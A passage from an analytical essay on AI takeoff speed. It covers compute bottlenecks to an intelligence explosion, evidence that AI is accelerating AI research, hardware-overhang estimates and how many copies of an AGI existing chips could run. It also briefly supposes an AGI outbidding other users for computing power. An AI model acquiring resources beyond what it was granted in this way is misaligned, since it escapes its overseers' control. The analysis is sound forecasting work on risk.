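Doubling the labour alone then makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. With hardware fixed, the loop would accelerate only if *r* were above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. The exponents are assumed, but almost any formula of this kind raises the threshold.

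#### Ways around the limit

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, anyone could run experiments of that size. But the experiments worth doing may grow as well. Once the best models are vastly larger, researchers may learn very little from tests on a model the size of GPT-3.

Small experiments can still be informative. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage in runs about a billionth the size of Astra's, although they couldn't accurately tell how large that advantage would become. Automated researchers could also plan each experiment more carefully, catch bugs before it started and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

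They might also focus on work that needs less computing, such as better instructions for existing models or better practice tasks. Epoch AI thinks progress through data could avoid much of the computing limit. But it suspects large gains without more training compute are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already.

Forethought points out that scale-dependence could even make an intelligence explosion more likely. If each new scale of computing makes new improvements possible, progress at past scales is a poor guide to how much remains to be found at larger ones. Automated researchers with training runs of 10³² FLOP might find many methods that nobody could have recognised at 10²⁷.

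Training time is another possible obstacle, because a new model can take months to train. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten each run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, the total would stay under 20 months, however many runs there were. If each took 75% as long, the total would stay under eight months. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the time from automated research to superintelligence one to three times as long.

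Epoch AI doubts there will be an explosion but still sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* is a little more open to very rapid improvement and doesn't find the bottlenecks clearly strong enough to prevent it.

The objection is fairly strong for improvements to language models, because many of them prove useful only in huge training runs. It is much weaker for the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind. By his estimate, the computing that trained Astra would be enough for 50,000 full-scale attempts at a human-level mind. If he is right, a lack of good ideas would hold back automated researchers long before a lack of chips did.

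### AI doing AI research in 2026

The fullest public evidence on how much AI speeds up research at a leading AI company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

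The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR suggests the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

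METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Reasoning models don't easily explain it either, because the acceleration Epoch AI linked to them began in 2024, well within METR's comparison period.

Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high a share of the speedup to credit to AI, because Anthropic has probably also expanded its computing for experiments. A company has good reason to buy more chips when its researchers can suddenly test more ideas. Counting the added computing separately brings AI's share below half. If the pace of progress doubled, an 80% share means AI by itself made progress 1.8 times as fast, while a share below half means less than 1.5 times. Outsiders can't easily settle this, since Anthropic redacted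 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings, so the estimate is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the other figures reasonably well. If AI took over 26% of the work and people moved to the remaining 74%, output would rise by a factor of at least 1.35 (1 ÷ 0.74), and by more if Claude also helped with the rest.

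Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, a judgment based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

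None of this shows that *r* is above 1. Research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, whether or not *r* is above 1, because labour is being added. The test will come when AI does nearly all the work and further gains have to come from better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on *r*. METR has seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

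#### A long-sought algorithm

AI has also found an algorithm for linear programming that people had wanted for decades. Linear programming means choosing quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, to get the best total within fixed limits. Since 1979 mathematicians have had methods that always finish in a reasonable number of steps, but they take more steps when the data has more digits. In a "strongly polynomial" method, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are.

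On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released such a method, found by AI. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts describes finding one as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI's release also settled the other.

The search for this method resembles the search for a simple core of intelligence, because experts worked on it for decades without knowing whether such a method existed. But mathematicians can prove how many steps a method takes without running it, whereas a new learning algorithm has to be trained before anyone knows how good it is. A theoretical breakthrough also may not reduce the computing needed. The 1979 method was a landmark, but it was slower than the simplex method from the 1940s on most practical problems.

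Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software. That now looks like an underestimate, because they lead a quarter of a company's research. He can still point out that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and that the gains went into making better language models. Finding a new way of learning is a much vaguer problem.

If an automated researcher found the approach Byrnes has in mind, the remaining work would cause little delay. He puts that work at 30 person-years, which ten thousand copies of the researcher working at human speed could finish in about a day if it divided perfectly. It would take longer in practice because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The jump he expects doesn't depend on AI speeding up AI research, but automated research could bring the discovery forward and leave people even less time to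 react.

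## From uncertain requirements to the chance of a jump

Not knowing how much computing AGI needs makes it hard to predict when AGI will arrive. This uncertainty doesn't imply that the advance itself will be abrupt, though people often conclude that it does.

Suppose we know only that today's methods would reach AGI somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10³³ FLOP, with every factor of ten equally likely. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, it takes about three and a half years to cover that range. The chance that AGI arrives in the first year is about 28%, and nobody could predict the month. But if a company releases a new model every two months, each has only about twice the effective compute of the last, so the first to count as AGI would normally be only a little better than its predecessor. Some ability might still appear suddenly between the two, but our uncertainty about the requirement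 wouldn't be the cause.

An advance can also be abrupt without being a surprise. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was abrupt, but it did not surprise anyone who had followed how far planes could fly.

### Four combinations

The chance of a jump depends jointly on how much computing general intelligence needs and how simple its algorithm is. Here "low" computing means less than the largest training runs use when someone finds the algorithm.

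| | Low computing | High computing |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple algorithm** | One discovery can bring AGI at once, perhaps to a small team | Ability rises as training runs grow, and rich companies get there first |
| **Complex algorithm** | The hardware is ready, but ability rises only as fast as people can build the parts | Progress waits for both parts and hardware, and is probably the slowest |

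A sudden jump follows directly only if the algorithm is simple and needs little computing. Even then, the jump requires that nobody found the algorithm earlier and that its first version is fairly efficient. If the algorithm needs a lot of computing, someone might discover it decades before the hardware is powerful enough and get unimpressive results, and AGI would arrive as the hardware improved.

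A complex algorithm could still produce a jump indirectly. Its parts might do little until the last one was in place, or automated researchers might build in months what would have taken people decades. The first route requires an extra assumption about how the parts fit together, and the second requires one about how well AI can do research.

The same requirement can also count as high at one time and low later, as hardware improves. In 2022 an algorithm that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would have been out of reach for OpenAI, which used about a fifth of that for GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about ten times that much.

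Suppose a simple algorithm exists that nobody has found, and that its requirement could be anywhere from 10²² to 10³² FLOP, with every factor of ten equally likely. Half of that range lies below Astra's training run, so there is a 50% chance that existing hardware is already good enough. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, that chance rises by about 7 percentage points a year. The longer the search for the algorithm takes, the more likely a jump is if the search succeeds.

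#### A simple learner without a jump

Jacob Cannell accepts much of the case for a simple algorithm but still expects fairly smooth progress. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimates that training a human-level mind takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. But he thinks researchers already have the right kind of algorithm. Over hundreds of millions of years, the nervous systems of distant lineages repeatedly evolved similar solutions, and in his view AI researchers have now found the same ones in neural networks. He therefore sees little chance of a radically different design that is just as general and thousands of times as efficient on existing chips.

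He compares AI with video games. Each new generation of hardware made new kinds of game possible, and programmers took only a few years to get the most out of that hardware. Even a very clever engineer is unlikely to get a 2020s game engine running on a graphics card from 2000.

The comparison is reasonable for language models, where many skilled people compete on the same problem. But it is better evidence about how quickly people exhaust an approach than about whether they have chosen the best one. Byrnes could accept everything Cannell says about games and still think that AI researchers have been pursuing the wrong approach.

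Cannell also argues that hardware limits how fast an AI could improve itself, because an AI that invents a better algorithm still has to train its successor. When he wrote, the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could do about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If a human-level mind takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the next level up takes ten times as much, training the successor would take all of them about twelve days.

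That limit has loosened considerably. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. The same training run would take about 17 hours on all of them. But nobody controls all those chips, and splitting one training run across the world would waste much of their capacity. Cannell expected hardware growth to weaken his argument, but he added that an AI would also have to outcompete a world that gets more capable every year.

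### Working out the hardware overhang

The central estimate for the lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP. If a new algorithm needed that much and the largest training runs used 10²⁷ FLOP, the hardware overhang would be a factor of a thousand.

To express this as a jump, we divide by the rate at which effective compute was already growing, using logarithms because the growth compounds:

years of progress = log(gain) ÷ log(growth per year)

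Alexander looked back at Cotra's forecast and found that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold jump equals 2.9 years of growth. His figure assumes that methods become about three times as efficient each year. If they become ten times as efficient, effective compute grows about 36-fold a year and the same jump equals 1.9 years of growth. The latest figures from Epoch AI imply 50-fold growth a year, which reduces this to 1.8 years.

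| Training compute the new algorithm needs | Gain over 10²⁷ FLOP | Years at 10.7-fold growth | Years at 36-fold growth | Years at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (the lifetime anchor with a fast brain) | 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the central lifetime anchor) | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 × 10²² FLOP (Byrnes's guess) | 50,000 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Other recent estimates of growth give similar results. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives yearly gains of fivefold in training compute and two- to sixfold in efficiency, or 10- to 30-fold combined. At those rates, a thousandfold gain would take two to three years.

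Two or three years of progress is substantial because AI has been improving very quickly. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a thousandfold gain might add 25 to 40 points at once. By comparison, GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out more than a year earlier.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The table shows how much less compute someone could use to reach a level of ability that current methods reach with 10²⁷ FLOP. If Astra is already AGI, as OpenAI suggests, the new algorithm would cut the compute needed to train AGI by a factor of a thousand and would probably allow something much more capable, but it wouldn't bring AGI any sooner.

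If Astra isn't AGI, the jump could be larger. Suppose current methods would need 10³⁰ FLOP to reach AGI and the new algorithm needs 10²⁴. That is a millionfold advantage, equivalent to 5.8 years of 10.7-fold annual growth or 3.5 years of 50-fold annual growth. A factor of a thousand would take AI from Astra's level to AGI. The remaining factor of a thousand is the hardware overhang, which would let developers go further by training a larger version. They would get the full benefit only if the algorithm worked as well in a huge training run as in a small one.

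A jump of a hundred years is impossible on this measure. At 10.7-fold growth a year, it would take a gain of about 10¹⁰³. The largest possible gain, from an algorithm that matched Astra after a single operation, would be 10²⁷, or 26 years of growth. After a ten-year jump, one H100 could learn in under a minute what Astra learned in its whole training run.

These limits apply only to levels of ability that current methods can reach. If the new algorithm could do something that no language model of any size could, no amount of growth in effective compute would equal it, and the number of years would be meaningless. Byrnes expects roughly this, and would say that language-model progress can't be used to measure a machine that learns in another way.

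The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, also depends on how fast the earlier trend was. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after about 2028, which might mean 1.6-fold growth a year instead of fivefold. If efficiency also improved threefold a year, a thousandfold jump would then equal about 4.4 years of progress. World output grows much more slowly, doubling about every 25 years, so an AI that doubled it in one year would put the world about 24 years ahead of the trend. The same discovery could therefore be a two-year jump in AI and a very large one in the economy.

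### How many copies existing chips could run

The overhang also affects how many copies of the system could start work once training ended. The number that could run at human speed is the combined speed of the available chips divided by the compute one copy needs. The brain estimates of that compute range from about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the most Byrnes thinks is needed, to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range based on the brain's mechanism.

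| Chips | Copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Copies at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips operating at the end of 2025 (16 million H100 equivalents) | 160 million | 16 million | 160,000 |
| OpenAI's share at that time (about 2 million) | 20 million | 2 million | 20,000 |
| The largest known data centre in November 2026 (1.5 million) | 15 million | 1.5 million | 15,000 |

UNESCO counted almost 9 million full-time researchers in the world in 2018. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chips could run nearly twice that many minds, each able to work around the clock. If it needs 10¹⁷, they could run one mind for every 55 researchers. Sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the total in operation has grown at that rate, the worldwide figures for the end of 2026 are 2.5 times those in the table.

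The table takes an H100's speed as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak rate of low-precision (8-bit) operations, which is about twice as high for an H100. If a mind could run at that precision, the same chips could run twice as many copies. But chips rarely reach their peak speed, and running them at only 40% of it would more than cancel the gain.

Memory limits could greatly reduce the number of minds the world's chips could run. Cannell puts the brain's storage capacity at about 10 terabytes and a high-end GPU's at about 100 gigabytes, so storing one mind would take a hundred GPUs. Copies of a language model avoid this problem by sharing one set of weights. But if every copy kept learning from its own work, as Byrnes expects a real AGI to do, the copies would soon differ and each would need its own storage. The world's 16 million chips could then hold only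 about 160,000 minds, however little arithmetic each one needed. At Byrnes's 2023 upper limit of about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) per mind, the chips could hold about 128 million. The higher limit he adopted in 2024 would reduce that to about 16 million.

A company also couldn't use all of these chips on the first day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The leading developers together probably used less than half, and other customers were using most of the rest. Cannell guessed that only about a tenth of the world's high-end GPUs would be available to rent at short notice. An AGI could probably outbid most other users, but that would take time, and other people would notice.

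### What years without a discovery tell us

Since about 2022 companies have been able to afford training runs as large as the lifetime anchor. Cannell argues that each year without a sudden leap is evidence against one, because researchers have explored more of the possible algorithms without finding a vastly better design. How strong this evidence is depends on how hard such a design would be to find.

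Suppose someone thought at the start of 2022 that there was a 30% chance of an undiscovered simple core that could reach AGI with this much computing. She was unsure how hard the core would be to find, so she divided the 30% equally among three levels of difficulty.

| Possibility | Chance of discovery each year, if true | Belief at the start | Belief after five years without a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
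| A core that is easy to find | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| A core that is fairly hard to find | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| A core that is very hard to find | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| No such core | 0% | 70% | 81% |

To get the last column, she multiplies each starting belief by the chance of five failures in a row and divides by the total for all four rows. For the easy core:

0.10 × 0.7⁵ = 0.017

0.017 ÷ 0.866 = 0.019, or about 2%

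Her probability that a core exists has fallen from 30% to 19%. Her probability that somebody finds it in the next year has fallen more steeply, from 4.2% to 1.5%, because the failures are mostly evidence against a core that is easy to find. They are almost no evidence against one that is very hard to find. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and an observer would have learned almost nothing from five of those years about whether a proof existed.

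The percentages are only for illustration, and the yearly chance of discovery is the hardest to justify. It depends on how many different ideas people try, which is not the same as the number of large training runs. There have been many runs, and Epoch AI's *Model counts* warns that the number of published models above a threshold such as 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times its projections, which cover only notable models. But most large runs train some kind of language model, and a hundred of those may be little better than one as a test of whether a brain-like algorithm exists.

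If the real search has been only a tenth as thorough as our imaginary forecaster assumed, the yearly chances fall to 3%, 1% and 0.2%. Five years of failure then only lower her belief from 30% to about 29%. Cannell thinks the search has been broad, while Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has been looking in the same place. Cannell's view rests partly on counting evolution's experiments as well as ours. So the two can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same five years.

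### Shulman's separate coincidence

The search may soon speed up a great deal if AI does more of the research. In many stories about a sudden jump, a new algorithm appears just as AI starts to improve itself. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI takeoff since the 2000s, objected to this combination in a 2021 online discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky.

Shulman expected AI to speed up research on chips and software, and thought that this alone could make progress extremely fast by the end. He argued that a new algorithm that vastly outperformed everything before it would be a "separate, additional miracle" at the same time, so a forecast of both is much less likely to be right than a forecast of the first alone. Ideas in past technology, including computer science, have not been very concentrated in a few huge breakthroughs. When thousands or millions of people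 contribute, their many small advances tend to average out into a fairly smooth trend.

He accepted that an important milestone is more likely than usual during a period of especially fast progress, such as the years after neural networks moved to GPUs. But he thought that most milestones would not come from a jump, and that an algorithmic leap with no precedent in computer science was even less likely.

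Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether the history of technology was relevant. He argued that whether a short, efficient algorithm for scientific reasoning exists is a fact about the world, and saw no reason it should have anything to do with the lengths of bridges. Yudkowsky strongly agreed. Cotra answered that the historical record helps to estimate how often someone finds a huge improvement in something many people are already trying hard to improve. She said nobody was claiming a deep similarity between bridges and minds.

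Cotra's answer is a good defence of using the record as a starting point, but Bensinger is right that the record should count for less as we learn more about AI itself. We now have a good deal of direct evidence. The two largest known improvements in language-model training, the Transformer and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text, were both far smaller than the leap Shulman doubted.

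Another reply is that the new algorithm may cause the research explosion by making AI good at research, in which case it is no coincidence that the two arrive together. This was a fair answer in 2021, but it is weaker in late 2026, because AI has started to run research without a breakthrough of that kind. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development work.

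But the two events still aren't independent, because automated researchers could also search for the algorithm. Suppose AI takes over research over a period of two years. If the search continues at its old pace, our imaginary forecaster gives a 2.7% chance that someone finds the simple core in that time. If automated researchers search ten times as fast, they do twenty years' worth of searching in those two years, and the chance rises to about 11%. Shulman's penalty is then about a quarter as severe, though still substantial. The increase would be smaller if the search depended mainly on large experiments, since those need chips as well as researchers.

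The jump would also stand out less. If AI-run research were already making a year of progress in about five weeks, a thousandfold gain would equal three and a half months of progress on the new trend, compared with 2.9 years on the old one. This would not help people trying to respond, because the trend itself would already be too fast for them.

### Would an earlier AGI mean a smaller overhang?

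In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang to argue for building AGI soon. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly. He thought an early arrival would probably slow the takeoff, partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang" (another name for a hardware overhang). A slower takeoff would leave more time to solve safety problems and adapt.

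*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case in more detail, though its two writers don't fully accept it. They agree that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be safer still, but the argument is that delay makes a slow takeoff less likely, because chips accumulate, more companies and countries join in, and agreement between them gets harder. A month of delay once powerful systems exist may also be more useful than a month beforehand, because researchers can study those systems.

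The writers add that a ban on large training runs would create an overhang. A rough calculation suggests they are right. Suppose the ban lasted two years, the supply of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and small experiments kept improving methods threefold a year. When the ban ended, developers would have about 6 times the hardware and 9 times the efficiency, a combined leap of about 56-fold. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that is 1.7 years of progress, so nearly all the delay would disappear at once. If the ban also stopped the supply of chips from growing, the leap would be only 9-fold, or about 11 months of progress.

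So the argument also supports making fewer chips, and OpenAI has done the opposite. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* makes this criticism, and its writer later added that OpenAI had secured computing deals in 2025 worth up to $1.5 trillion. The company could answer that chips don't form an overhang while developers are using them fully. That answer works if AGI comes from training ever larger language models, but not if somebody later finds an algorithm that needs a thousandth of the computing, because all those chips would be available to run it.

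Byrnes argues instead, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, that if a gaming PC can run an AGI, the overhang is already enormous and it is far too late to prevent that overhang. By early 2023 people had bought about 130,000 of the graphics cards he has in mind, apparently mostly for their own PCs.

Which of them is right depends on the requirement. If the unknown algorithm needs 10²⁶ FLOP, Altman has a point. The largest training runs in 2022 were about five times too small, so its discoverer would have had to wait for more hardware, but by 2026 there was a tenfold overhang. If it needs 2 × 10²² FLOP, as Byrnes later guessed, hurrying would have achieved little, because small groups could already have afforded it. Even then, the overhang has grown from about 1,000-fold to 50,000-fold since GPT-4, which allows many more copies and much larger minds. Byrnes may therefore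 go a little too far in giving the argument almost no weight.

He also doubts that the first AGI will be so inefficient that it needs one of the world's largest computing clusters. People run far more experiments on small clusters than on big ones, so a startup or a university group could easily be the first to find an algorithm that learns much faster. He thinks such a group might try to reach human level on the computers it already had before doing the work to spread the algorithm over a hundred thousand chips. The overhang would then take effect in two stages. One laboratory would have a single human-level system, and after a large company adapted the method, there would be millions of copies or something far more capable.
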